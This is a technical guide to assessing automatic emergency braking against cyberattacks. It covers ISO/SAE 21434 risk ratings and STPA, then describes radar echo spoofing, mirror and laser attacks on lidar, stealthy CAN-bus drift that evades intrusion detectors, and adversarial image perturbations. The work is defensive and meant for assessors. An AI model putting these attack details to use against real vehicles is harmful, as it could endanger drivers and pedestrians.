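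The first damage scenario, "unexpected activation or deactivation of the brakes", combines false braking with missed braking. An assessor should assess them separately, because a measure against one can worsen the other. The moderate rating holds only if the warning appears and the driver notices it.

### Two attacks rated step by step

For each damage scenario, the analyst describes the threat scenarios that could cause it and the attack paths that lead to it. Della Monica and colleagues did this using STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, including spoofing and elevation of privilege (gaining more control over a system than one should have). They found 99 threats to AEB and rated 4% as critical and 25% as high.

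Impact has four categories, which are safety, financial, operational and privacy. Each gets a rating of negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the safety scale follows the severity classes of ISO 26262. Feasibility runs from Very low to High. The most detailed of the standard's example methods adds up points for the effort an attack needs, so fewer points mean an easier attack. Breier and Hou list the values:

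| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |

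A total of up to 13 points means High feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low. One of the standard's example formulas then gives the risk as R = 1 + I × F. The impact I is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 from negligible to severe, and the feasibility F takes the same values from Very low to High, so R lies between 1 and 5.

In the missed-braking scenario, AEB detects a pedestrian and requests hard braking, but an attacker on the CAN bus replaces the request with zero. Berdich and Groza rate the impact as severe (I = 2) and consider eight attack paths. Attacks through the diagnostic port or the cellular connection have High feasibility, so their risk value is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. An attack through the USB port has Medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. The other paths, which include a corrupted software update and extra hardware hidden in the car, have Low feasibility and a risk value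 of 3. If the attacker only blocks the request, the impact drops to moderate and the risk value for the diagnostic port drops to 3.

An attacker could cause false braking by creating a phantom object in the radar data of a car on a motorway. Della Monica and colleagues class radar spoofing as critical, with high impact and Medium feasibility. If the impact is severe, the formula above gives a risk value of 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. Della Monica and colleagues used a different calculation, which gives safety five times the weight of operational harm and twenty times that of privacy. They published no scores for individual threats, so readers can't check how they reached this rating.

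The points table shows how much a feasibility rating can depend on whether the attacker has a published method to follow. If the attacker has one and needs up to a month (4 points), expert skill (6), public information (0), an easy window of opportunity (1) and specialised equipment (4), the points add up to 15, which is Medium. If the attacker has to develop the method first and needs up to six months, the total rises to 28, feasibility drops to Very low and the risk falls from 4 to 1.

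Berdich and Groza mention sensor deception only in passing. They rate its feasibility as at least Medium but attach it to scenarios in which AEB lacks the data for a calculation, which they rate as moderate, giving a risk of 2.5. A false echo fits better under their scenario in which AEB works with a wrong distance, which they rate as severe, and this raises the risk to 4. The choice of scenario matters because, according to Breier and Hou, organisations commonly act only on risks of 3 or more.

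In the last step, risk treatment, a manufacturer can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it (with an insurer, for example) or retain it. Berdich and Groza choose to reduce every risk, since insurance doesn't prevent deaths and removing AEB would remove its safety benefit. They require cryptographic authentication, which lets a control unit verify who sent a message, and a counter that helps it detect replayed messages. With the 8-bit counter that a current industry standard allows, a replayed message has about a 1 in 256 chance of carrying the right count. They therefore want a counter of at least 32 bits, which would need the longer messages of CAN FD, a newer version of the CAN bus.

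Della Monica and colleagues recommend authentication and encryption against radar spoofing too. This advice is doubtful, because authentication protects the messages between control units, but a radar echo has no signature to check. The radar would measure the false echo and pass it on in an authentic message.

### Finding sensor attacks from the braking command

The false echo shows a general weakness of asset lists. If the listed assets are messages, an attack that gives a sensor false input damages none of them. Della Monica and colleagues' table of severe safety threats similarly omits the camera, although false input to the camera can cause AEB to miss a pedestrian.

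System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that starts from the braking command. The analyst asks how the command could be unsafe even if no component has failed. AEB might not give the command when the car needs to brake, or might give it when braking is dangerous. It might also give the command too early or too late, end it too soon, or hold it too long. Each of these is an unsafe control action, and the analyst then looks for everything that could cause it.

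In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) applied STPA to a car with radar, cameras and lidar. One of their five safety constraints requires the car to brake within a set time once the nearest object ahead is within a set distance. They found 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of them related to AEB, and 15 hazard scenarios. They then collected published attacks on the three sensors, sorted them into 11 types by their effect and matched them to the hazard scenarios, which produced 102 attack scenarios. AEB fails to brake in one of these because an adversarial patch keeps the camera from detecting a pedestrian, and in another because jamming masks the radar's echoes with noise.

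The analyst can turn each scenario into a test by placing it in a concrete traffic scene. Shimizu and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked vehicles while a jammer ahead disturbs the car's radar. The car hit the pedestrian when it relied on radar alone but stopped in time when it also used the camera.

*Considering Safety and Security in AV Functions* (Sharma, 2019) applies STPA to the AEB of a driverless car and treats attacks and faults together. For each part of the control loop, Sharma considers information that is missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed, and lists the same four possible causes: spoofing, a failed component, an unsuitable power supply or a communication failure. A requirement that the car cope with a missing speed reading therefore covers an attack as well as a broken wire. Sharma also includes injuries to passengers from braking without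 a collision, which an analyst who thinks only about crashes could easily overlook.

STPA also has gaps. Sharma assumes that someone keeps the camera lenses clean, but an attacker could cover them with paint. Shimizu and colleagues' scenarios depend on their list of known attacks. The only lidar attack on the list is blinding, so none of the 102 scenarios involves false lidar points. STPA also gives no ratings, so it cannot replace a TARA, but an assessor can use it to find the scenarios and then rate them in the TARA.

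### How much a rating depends on the method

The two AEB analyses rate attacks through the diagnostic port differently. Berdich and Groza rate them High because cheap devices that plug into the port are common. Della Monica and colleagues treat the port as an "adjacent" route and rate them Medium. An analyst who regards plugging in a device as physical access could rate the same attacks Very low. For a severe impact, the formula gives these ratings risk values of 5, 4 and 1, respectively.

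ISO/SAE 21434 allows this because it doesn't prescribe a method for rating attack feasibility. The simplest of its three example methods bases the rating only on how the attacker reaches the target: High for a network, Medium for an adjacent connection, Low for local access and Very low for physical access. Della Monica and colleagues chose this method because they lacked a detailed design. Breier and Hou show that another example, based on a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, also rates every attack with physical access as Very low, however badly protected the device is. A roadside attack is hard to place on such scales because the attacker neither touches the car nor connects to it.

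The points method can distinguish an open debug port from a well-protected chip, but its ratings can change with the assumed attacker. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check on a software update received all four ratings. It was rated Very low for the first person to develop it and High for a car's owner who repeats a published attack, with a workshop employee and a thief in between.

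Breier and Hou propose rating hardware attacks on the assumption that the attacker copies a published method and has the widest plausible access. Protection would not lower the rating until the manufacturer has evidence that it works. In an example using an imaginary gateway unit, these rules led to treatment or further evaluation for five attack paths that the other two methods had scored at 1 or 2. The impact ratings and the evidence in this example were assumptions. Breier and Hou also applied their reasoning to ten published attacks, but all ten had succeeded, so the exercise cannot show how often the rules would require unnecessary tests.

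They exclude sensor spoofing, which they think needs its own interpretation of feasibility. They mention an idea from smart card certification that would help, which is to rate the work of developing an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another unit. Someone planning to deceive a camera could buy the same model from a scrapyard and practise for months, then need only a few seconds at the roadside, so a single window-of-opportunity rating can't describe both stages.

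ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which was about to appear in October 2026, may make such judgements more explicit. It develops the four cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL1 to CAL4), which determine how rigorous the security work has to be. It also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating an attack should have once the protections are in place. For the phantom radar object, a manufacturer could set a target of Low and then have to justify it. The assurance levels may help less with hardware attacks. In ISO/SAE 21434's example, they depend on impact and type of access, so an attack with severe impact gets only CAL2 if it needs physical access.

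### A stealthy attack with the same score as a crude one

None of these feasibility methods accounts for whether the car would detect the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) used a simulated lane-keeping system to show that this omission can be serious. Their attacker can read the messages on an unprotected CAN bus and change one of them, the car's reported distance from the centre of the lane. The attacker learns from recordings of normal driving how this value usually changes over time and how much it normally deviates from predictions. The attacker then sends false values that drift from the true ones slowly enough to stay within the usual deviation. The controller corrects for an error that doesn't exist and steers the car out of its lane, while the reported position still looks normal.

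The car ended up 1.25 m from its intended path, in a lane with a half-width of 0.9 m, and spent 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds under attack outside the lane. Seven monitors, including five trained intrusion detection systems, checked the data, each set to give false alarms on 1% of normal samples. During the stealthy attack, none gave an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples. During cruder attacks that also pushed the car out of its lane, the best monitor gave an alarm on 66% to 100% of samples.

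| Attack | Points | Feasibility | Best monitor's alarm rate | Risk value | Score with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, recordings only | 8 | High | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, confidential design data | 21 | Low | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Frozen value | 1 | High | 66% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replayed messages | 8 | High | 79% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 1 | High | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Blocked messages | 1 | High | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

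Earlier stealthy attacks required confidential knowledge of the car's design, and a TARA would rate them as Low. The attack from recordings does the same damage but scores 13 points lower. Seven of those points come off because it doesn't need the design data, three because it needs less expertise and three because it takes less time. This result is somewhat fragile because it assumes a "moderate" window of opportunity for someone who has to get between a sensor and its control unit. If the window were rated "difficult", the total would be 14 and the rating Medium.

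The standard calculation gives the stealthy attack a risk of 5, the same as four attacks that the monitors easily detect. To separate them, ud din and Ahmed propose the score 1 + I × F × E, where E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. For the frozen value, E is 0.34, so the score is 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.34, or about 2.4.

The score is better than ignoring detection, but using it unchanged for AEB would be risky. An alarm rate of 66% could mean that the alarm began at once and flickered, or that it began more than three seconds late and stayed on. A delay of half a second can decide whether AEB prevents a collision. An alarm also reduces harm only if the car responds well, and in the simulation the frozen value took the car up to 64 m off course despite the alarms. The 1% false-alarm setting is also unrealistic because, at 1,000 samples a second, it means about ten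 false alarms every second of normal driving. It would be safer to leave the risk value unchanged and record next to it how soon the alarm came and whether the car then avoided the harm.

It is also uncertain whether the attack itself would work on AEB. The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and drove at 20 km/h, and each result is an average of three runs. Lane keeping works continuously, so a small error has time to build up, while emergency braking lasts only a second or two. When Berdich and Groza simulated stealthy attacks on AEB, changing the reported distance caused no collision, but changing the braking request did. The problem with the ratings remains whether or not the attack works on AEB, because the formula is the same for every function of the car.

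### Whether AI tools make attacks easier

Time and expertise account for 27 of the 57 points an attack can score, and both could fall if AI tools did part of the attacker's work. The evidence for this is indirect. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, a system that uses language models to work out the steps an attacker could take from a description of a vehicle's components, and to rate their feasibility. In four automotive projects, it found 11 attack paths that penetration tests confirmed and the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. Its analyses also scored higher than human experts' for novelty and for fit with the actual vehicle. These results concern defenders, who have design documents that an outsider usually lacks, and the study didn't measure how much time or skill an attacker would save.

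Even a moderate reduction in the time and expertise an attack requires could change its rating. In the phantom-object example, an attack that took six months to develop scored 28 points. If an AI tool cut the work to a month and let a proficient person do what had required an expert, the score would fall to 12, raising feasibility from Very low to High and the risk from 1 to 5. An assessor should therefore date every rating that is low mainly because of time or expertise, and reassess it regularly while the car is on the road.

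## Testing radar and lidar against false signals and objects

The threat analysis rated the risk of a phantom object in a car's radar data at 4 out of 5, assuming the attack has Medium feasibility. An assessor can check that assumption by working out how accurately an attacker must imitate an echo, then testing whether the car brakes in response to the false echo. Researchers have falsified radar and lidar data many times, but they have much less often shown that a vehicle acted on the false data, and rarely with its other sensors working.

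### How radar and lidar measure distance and speed

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars. They send out chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from an object at distance d returns after a delay of τ = 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the frequency of the outgoing signal has risen. The radar mixes the echo with the outgoing signal to get the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. If the chirp's frequency rises at a rate S, the beat frequency is f = Sτ, and the distance is d = cf/(2S).

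If the frequency rises by 20 MHz every microsecond and a car is 30 m ahead, the echo takes 0.2 microseconds to return, so the beat frequency is 4 MHz. The formula converts this back to 30 m.

One chirp is too short to reveal movement, so the radar sends a rapid series of chirps and compares the echo's phase (its position within the wave cycle) from one chirp to the next. If an object approaches at speed v and the chirps are a time T apart, the phase changes by 4πvT/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm. A car approaching a stationary object at 50 km/h covers 0.7 mm in 50 microseconds, which changes the phase by about 128 degrees. The radar can measure this change easily, so it obtains speed within a single series of chirps.

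*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that radar finds direction by comparing the signal at several receiving antennas. Software then separates objects from noise. It usually estimates the noise around each combination of distance and speed, and accepts a detection only if the signal is well above that level. An attacker can exploit this step to hide a real object.

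Lidar sends out a pulse of laser light, directly measures the time Δt until the reflection returns, and calculates the distance as d = cΔt/2.

### Why a false echo needs accurate timing

Light travels 300 m in a microsecond. Radar and lidar halve the distance a signal travels because it goes out and back, so a false echo that arrives 1 microsecond late appears 150 m too far away.

| Timing error | Error in apparent distance |
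|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 150 m |
| 0.1 microseconds | 15 m |
| 20 nanoseconds | 3 m |
| 6.7 nanoseconds | 1 m |

In the earlier example, AEB on a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h started braking 16.7 m from the obstacle. If an attacker tried to create a phantom at that distance but sent the echo 0.1 microseconds late, the phantom would appear at 31.7 m. The time to collision would then be 2.3 s, too long to trigger the brakes.

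The phantom's apparent motion must also match that of a real object. As the car approaches a stationary object at 50 km/h, the echo's delay shrinks by 93 nanoseconds each second. In radar data, the phase must change at a matching rate. If an object's distance falls by 14 m each second while its phase indicates no motion relative to the car, tracking software can reasonably reject it.

*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) reports that radar receivers also discard beat frequencies above about 10 to 20 MHz. For the chirp in the example, a 15 MHz limit corresponds to a delay of 0.75 microseconds, and a false signal outside that window produces no object.

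These demands made early attacks impractical. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who generated chirps had to synchronize with the radar to within a nanosecond, and that some researchers did this by connecting their device to the radar with a cable.

### Radar attacks without prior knowledge of the radar

*Who is in Control?* (2020) describes roadside attacks by people who know which radar the car has, and therefore the shape and timing of its chirps. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76–78 GHz that created several moving phantom objects at chosen angles. The next two attacks did not require knowing the radar's settings in advance.

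The mmSpoof device receives the radar's chirp, shifts its frequency slightly and sends it back. Because the radar calculates distance from a difference in frequency, the echo appears to come from nearer or farther away than the device. The radar's own signal supplies the timing, so the attacker doesn't need a synchronised clock.

MadRadar receives a few series of chirps from the target radar, estimates their pattern and predicts when the next series will start. It can then send a false echo to add an object. To hide a real object, it sends a signal that looks like clutter around the object's position. The target radar's software raises its detection threshold there, and the real echo no longer exceeds it. Combining the two attacks makes an object appear to move.

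| | mmSpoof | MadRadar |
|---|---|---|
| Radar under attack | commercial, 24 GHz | experimental, 1.5 GHz |
| Effect | false distance and speed | objects added, hidden or moved |
| Test with moving vehicles | radar on a slow-moving car, attacker stationary | attacker at 47 km/h, car with radar at 16 km/h |
| Distance error | median 1.8% | within 9.7 m in 90% of trials |
| Speed error | median 2.7% | within 1.8 m/s in 90% of trials |
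| Control over direction | none | none |
| Radar connected to brakes | no | no |

Vennam and colleagues report "success rates" of 98.23% for distance and 97.34% for speed. These figures are 100% minus the median error, so they measure how accurate the false readings were. An assessor who mistook them for the share of successful attacks would overstate the evidence. In the tests with a moving car, the false echo appeared about 30 m farther away than the device. In tests at a fixed distance of 35 m, it appeared as close as 5 m.

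In one MadRadar test, the attacker and the radar were stationary while a car drove away at about 9 m/s. The car was 50 m away when the attack began, and the radar immediately stopped detecting it. In the test with moving vehicles, the radar showed the attacker's car approaching when it was driving away.

The MadRadar prototype's distance error would matter for AEB, because a phantom intended for 16.7 m could appear anywhere from 7 to 26 m away. Hunt and colleagues attribute the error to their hardware, which worked at a much lower frequency than a car radar and could not separate objects less than about 6 m apart. In their simulation of a full-scale automotive radar, 90% of phantoms were within 1.09 m and 0.12 m/s of the intended values. That would be accurate enough to trigger AEB, but nobody has confirmed this accuracy with the same method on a real 77 GHz radar.

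In the threat analysis, these results mainly lower the score for knowledge of the system from 7 to 0, because the attacker can learn the radar's settings by listening. The equipment score is less certain. Vennam said that anyone could build the prototype from off-the-shelf parts (UC San Diego's *Team Develops New “Attacker” Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety*), while Hunt and colleagues expect hardware for the full automotive band to cost tens of thousands of dollars. These estimates are compatible because mmSpoof worked in the much narrower 24 GHz band, so an assessor should rate the equipment for the band that the car's radar uses.

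### Varying the radar signal

To make a radar's signal harder to predict, Hunt and colleagues randomised the start of each series of chirps with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. By the arithmetic above, a phantom timed for the expected start would typically miss its intended position by about 150 m, and in the test the attacker lost control of the phantom. When they then spread the attack signal over about 1,000 m and a wide range of speeds, the radar again failed to detect the real car.

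Random timing therefore protects against false braking better than against missed braking. An attacker must put a false object in the right place but can hide a real one by covering a large area. The wider attack may be easier to notice, since it is unusual for a radar to lose every object at once, but Hunt and colleagues didn't test a detector for it.

Random timing doesn't stop mmSpoof, which returns whatever the radar sends. Vennam and colleagues suggest changing the chirp's slope faster than the attacker can measure it, for example by varying it with every chirp. A fixed frequency shift corresponds to a different distance at each slope. If the slope rose by 10%, an offset of 30 m would shrink to about 27 m, while the measured distance to a real object would not change.

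Neither group measured the drawbacks of these defences. Vennam and colleagues expect that changing the slope with every chirp would make the radar's processing much more complex. In 2023, Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial car radar that could randomise its chirps in this way. A manufacturer that relies on either defence should measure how much detection range and speed accuracy the radar loses, and how much longer it takes to report an object.

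A second radar in a different band would also help, because a device built for 24 GHz does not affect a radar at 77 GHz. High-resolution radar can help distinguish a simple phantom from a real car, which returns many echoes from different parts of its body. Vennam and colleagues think their device could still degrade such a radar's performance, though it couldn't create a convincing car.

Interference from other vehicles' radars complicates all of these defences. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, simulated traffic in which every vehicle has an FMCW radar. They found a high risk of radar malfunctions in dense traffic, even without an attacker. An alarm that treats all interference as hostile would therefore go off on busy roads. The assessor needs recordings from dense traffic to measure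 how often a proposed defence reacts to harmless signals.

Existing methods for removing interference may not help against an attack. Most detect a sudden disturbance in the received signal and remove it. Hunt and colleagues designed their hiding signal to resemble the radar's own chirps so closely that no such disturbance appears.

### Phantom objects and hidden objects from mirrors

A mirror can create false lidar points without electronics, and like mmSpoof it avoids the timing problem by returning the sensor's own signal. If a laser pulse reflects off a mirror onto a wall and returns the same way, the lidar records a point in the direction of the mirror, at the one-way length of the path. If the mirror is 5 m away and the wall is 4 m from the mirror, the point appears 9 m away, behind the mirror, where there may be only open road.

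In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested this with a Kia Soul that had a roof-mounted lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. With the smallest mirror, the software reported an unknown object with low confidence. With larger ones, it reported a vehicle, at 65% and then 74% confidence. They then let the car drive itself through a turn at 8 km/h past the largest mirror, about 0.6 m² in area.

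| Mirror angle to the lidar's forward axis | Where the phantom appeared | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | a few metres ahead, with the turn almost complete | stopped immediately and very abruptly |
| 45° | ahead of the car as it entered the curve | slowed briefly, then stopped in mid-turn |
| 60° | on the planned path, before the turn | stopped well before the junction |

The car stopped in every attack that Yahia and colleagues count as successful, but not necessarily in every attempt. This is still stronger evidence than the radar studies provide, because false data made a real vehicle brake. However, the vehicle was a research car that relied mainly on lidar. Many production cars have AEB without lidar, and a roadside mirror would not affect them in this way.

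Yahia and colleagues expect the danger to grow with speed, but their measurements suggest that a stop from higher speed, though more dangerous, is less likely. According to the model they fitted to their test data, the largest mirror produces a phantom along only about 3 m of the car's approach. The car covers that distance in 1.4 s at 8 km/h but in 0.22 s at 50 km/h, which is enough for about two scans by a lidar that scans ten times a second. Software that requires three consecutive detections, as the radar software on Akula and colleagues' golf cart did, would ignore the phantom at that speed. The 3 m figure applies to one lidar and one layout, so an assessor should measure it again for the car under test.

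Mirrors can also hide objects. Yahia and colleagues placed a mirror between the stationary car and a 50 cm traffic cone 4 m ahead. The cone disappeared from the lidar data at all four angles tested, from 0° to 45°. The mirror reflected the pulses to the ground or elsewhere, and Autoware marked the space as free. This may be harder to detect than a gap in the data, because the lidar still receives plausible returns from the road surface.

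The hidden cone shows that the sensor and the mapping software can fail, but the car did not drive towards it. Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car would be harder, because the angles change constantly and the mirror would have to cover a larger object. A camera or radar might also detect the mirror, which is itself an obstacle.

### Defences against mirrors

Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, and the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle against the warm road. Where the lidar detected a phantom vehicle, the thermal image showed only the temperature of the ground.

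This evidence is useful but incomplete. A cardboard box or a car parked overnight may also be close to the temperature of the road, so a lack of contrast does not prove that nothing is there. If AEB ignored every lidar object without a heat signature, it would miss some real ones. Yahia and colleagues also warn that hot weather reduces contrast and that thermal cameras have low resolution. They did not connect the camera to the driving software or measure how often the camera check would reject a real obstacle, the error that matters most for AEB.

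They also propose software that recognises mirror reflections by their brightness and pulse shape. They have not built this software, which would need training data with labelled materials.

Checking consistency over time is simpler, and an assessor can calculate the delay it adds. At ten scans a second, waiting for three detections takes at least 0.2 s after the first one, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. If the lidar has tracked another car from far away, the wait ends long before braking begins. But when a pedestrian steps out at the last moment, the wait would use up almost half of the 0.43 s margin in the earlier braking example.

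### Laser attacks on lidar

An attacker can also fire laser pulses at the lidar. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that the attacker can insert only a limited number of false points, within a narrow range of angles. A nearby object reflects many pulses, so a convincing nearby phantom needs many accurately placed points. They say that creating an object less than 5 m away is still difficult against modern lidars and robust detection software.

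Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. If a lidar shifts its pulses by random amounts of up to 1 microsecond, and an attacker can't predict the shifts, the false points will scatter over 150 m. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers have adapted to some of these lidars.

Hiding an object from lidar also requires less accuracy than faking one. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of test data for lidar attacks, includes a simulated version of an attack that fires rapid pulses while the lidar scans a chosen region. The pulses disrupt the true returns, so the lidar doesn't record the object. Random timing probably gives less protection against this attack, for the same reason as with radar.

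*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks on lidar that distort a vehicle's estimate of its own position by checking that estimate against motion sensors, which lasers can't deceive. The check would not detect a phantom obstacle, because an object ahead does not change the car's motion until the car brakes.

### Which links from sensor to brakes researchers have tested

A false reading causes harm only if it passes through every later stage of the system. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and represented each attack as a chain of errors, from the false signal through detection, tracking and planning to the vehicle's movement. An error must meet certain conditions to reach the next stage, such as being precise enough and lasting long enough. Applying this method to the main demonstrations above shows how far along the chain the evidence from each one extends.

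| Link | mmSpoof | MadRadar | Mirror, phantom object | Mirror, hidden cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data became false | yes | yes, on a prototype | yes | yes |
| Software accepted a false object or missed a real one | not tested beyond the radar's own readings | yes, in the radar's software | yes | yes |
| Error persisted despite other sensors | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
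| Vehicle behaved wrongly | not tested | not tested | yes, at 8 km/h | not tested |

The gap in the third row is common. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine sensors. The other 55 might still work on such systems, because some attacks on lidar alone can dominate the combined result. But an assessor can't infer from a single-sensor test how a car with radar and a camera will behave.

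Zhang and colleagues note that a false object usually has to be close to cause hard braking, but lidar phantoms are hardest to make at close range. They suggest that a more distant phantom could work if it appears to be moving into the car's path, because software that predicts movement may brake for the expected conflict. AEB has a similar weakness because it reacts to time to collision. A phantom 30 m away is 2.2 s from a car that approaches it at 50 km/h. If the phantom also appears to drive towards the car at 40 km/h, the time falls to 1.2 s, an effect that a test varying only the phantom's distance would miss.

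Simplified test software can overstate or understate how well an attack would work on a real driving system. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a prediction model and treat the result as a driving system. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths objects' paths and may not predict movement for objects that are nearly stationary. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work on the simplified software and fail on Apollo.

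Late data can be as harmful as false data. A program that combines lidar and camera data missed a vehicle 10 m ahead when Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second. They imposed the delay themselves on recorded data, so the result shows how sensitive the program is to delay, but not that an attacker could cause one.

Fifteen specialists reviewed a sample of the chains, each judging a chain for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the chains correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty. The method is therefore better for choosing tests than for predicting their results.

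### What to vary in a test

The published results suggest at least six conditions that an assessor should vary.

| Condition | Range to cover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | from well before the normal braking point to a few metres | close lidar phantoms are harder to create but more likely to cause hard braking |
| Angle | straight ahead and to both sides | mirrors change when a phantom appears, and some radar attacks can't change its direction |
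| Car's speed | from walking pace to AEB's upper limit | a phantom that lasts a second at 8 km/h may last two scans at 50 km/h |
| Phantom's movement | fixed to the road, moving with the car, approaching | tracking and time to collision depend on it |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow | bad weather weakens lidar and lidar attacks alike |
| Start and duration | before and after the braking point, from one scan to several seconds | a brief error may disappear in tracking |

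Testing every combination on a track would take too long, but *ATLAS* can help assessors make a first selection of lidar attacks. It contains more than 460,000 lidar scans based on 195 real drives of about 20 s each. The scans vary in the number of false points, the phantom's position, the width of the hidden region and the timing of the attack. Some phantoms stay at one place on the road, as if the attacker were at the roadside, and others keep a constant position relative to the car. Because the attacks are simulated, assessors can use the data to find which ones confuse the detection software, but not whether a real laser could produce them. They can then test the worst cases on the track, along with a few that seemed harmless, to check the selection.

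An assessor can't assume that dry weather is the worst case for a mirror attack on lidar. Yahia and colleagues tested only on dry days. Rain might weaken the attack by scattering the laser light, but it could also leave the car with fewer true lidar points to contradict a false one.

### Separating a fooled sensor from a fooled vehicle

The assessor should record data at each stage against one clock: the raw sensor data, each sensor's list of objects, the combined list, the warning, the brake request and the car's actual deceleration. The assessor should also record the pedal and steering inputs, to rule out the driver's influence on AEB.

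If a phantom appears in the radar's object list for 0.8 s but never enters the combined list, and the car doesn't brake, the attack has affected only the radar's output. If the phantom enters the combined list for 0.3 s and triggers only a warning, the attack has got further through the system without causing false braking. If the car brakes, the recordings show how long the error took to pass through each stage, which indicates where a defence would have had time to act.

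To test an attack that hides an object, the assessor needs a real soft target and an identical run without the attack. The assessor can then compare when the car detected the target and requested braking in each run. If the target appears in the raw data but not in the object list, the fault is in the detection software. Poisoned training data could also cause this fault.

If a manufacturer refuses access to the internal data, an outside assessor can measure only warnings and deceleration. The assessor should then report whether the vehicle reacted, but not claim to know which sensor the attack affected. A car that does not react may have rejected the phantom, or the attack may never have reached the sensor. To tell these apart, the assessor can place a separate sensor of the same model beside the car's own and check whether it registers the phantom.

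The number of runs limits what a negative result can prove. If the car does not brake for a phantom object in any of 20 runs, the true rate of false braking under those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 runs without false braking. An assessor with time for only a few dozen runs should therefore repeat the most dangerous conditions many times and test other conditions once each, only to look for weaknesses.

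## Testing camera perception against deceptive images and lights

Placing a phantom object in radar data requires timing accurate to within nanoseconds. Deceiving a camera does not require such precision, because a camera records any light that reaches it, whether from a pedestrian, a poster, a projector or a flashing lamp. It is harder to mislead the neural network that interprets the images for long enough to affect braking. Researchers have often misled such networks in the laboratory, but much less often on production cars.

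### How a computed change hides an object

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue light. A detector's network combines these numbers in layers, first into edges and textures and then into larger shapes. It uses the result to place boxes around objects and give each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a cut-off, which might be 0.5.

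Many detectors add up the evidence for an object into a single number z and convert it into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is 2.2, the score is 0.90. Suppose a pedestrian fills 100 × 100 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, and each of these 30,000 values has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 in z. An attacker can shift every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers z, which reduces z by 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3. The score falls to 0.31 and the software discards the detection, although each colour value has changed by less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image.

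Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift z by only about 0.02. A detector can therefore work well despite camera noise and still fail against a computed pattern. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for these attacks to work.

An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the pattern by solving one optimisation problem:

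maximise over δ: E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)], subject to |δ| ≤ ε

x is the image, δ is the change made to it, and ε is the limit on the size of that change. The detector f processes the changed image under a viewing condition t, such as a particular distance, angle or brightness. The detection loss L measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer y, and E_t averages this loss over many viewing conditions. For an adversarial patch, the limit applies to the area of the change, and the attacker can alter the pixels inside that area by any amount.

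### From a digital image to a moving car

An attacker outside the car can't edit the camera's pixels one by one, as *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. The attacker has to put the deceptive pattern on a physical object, and the pattern must still work when the lighting, background and camera position change. The attack can weaken at each step from digital design to use on the road.

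| Step | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|
| Digital image | nothing, but the attacker needs access to the image data |
| Printed or projected image | fine detail, some colours, and control over everything outside the pattern |
| View from a moving car | a steady view, because the pattern's size, angle and brightness keep changing |
| The car's own network | errors that exist only in the network used to compute the pattern |
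| Whole vehicle | brief errors that tracking bridges, and errors that other sensors correct |

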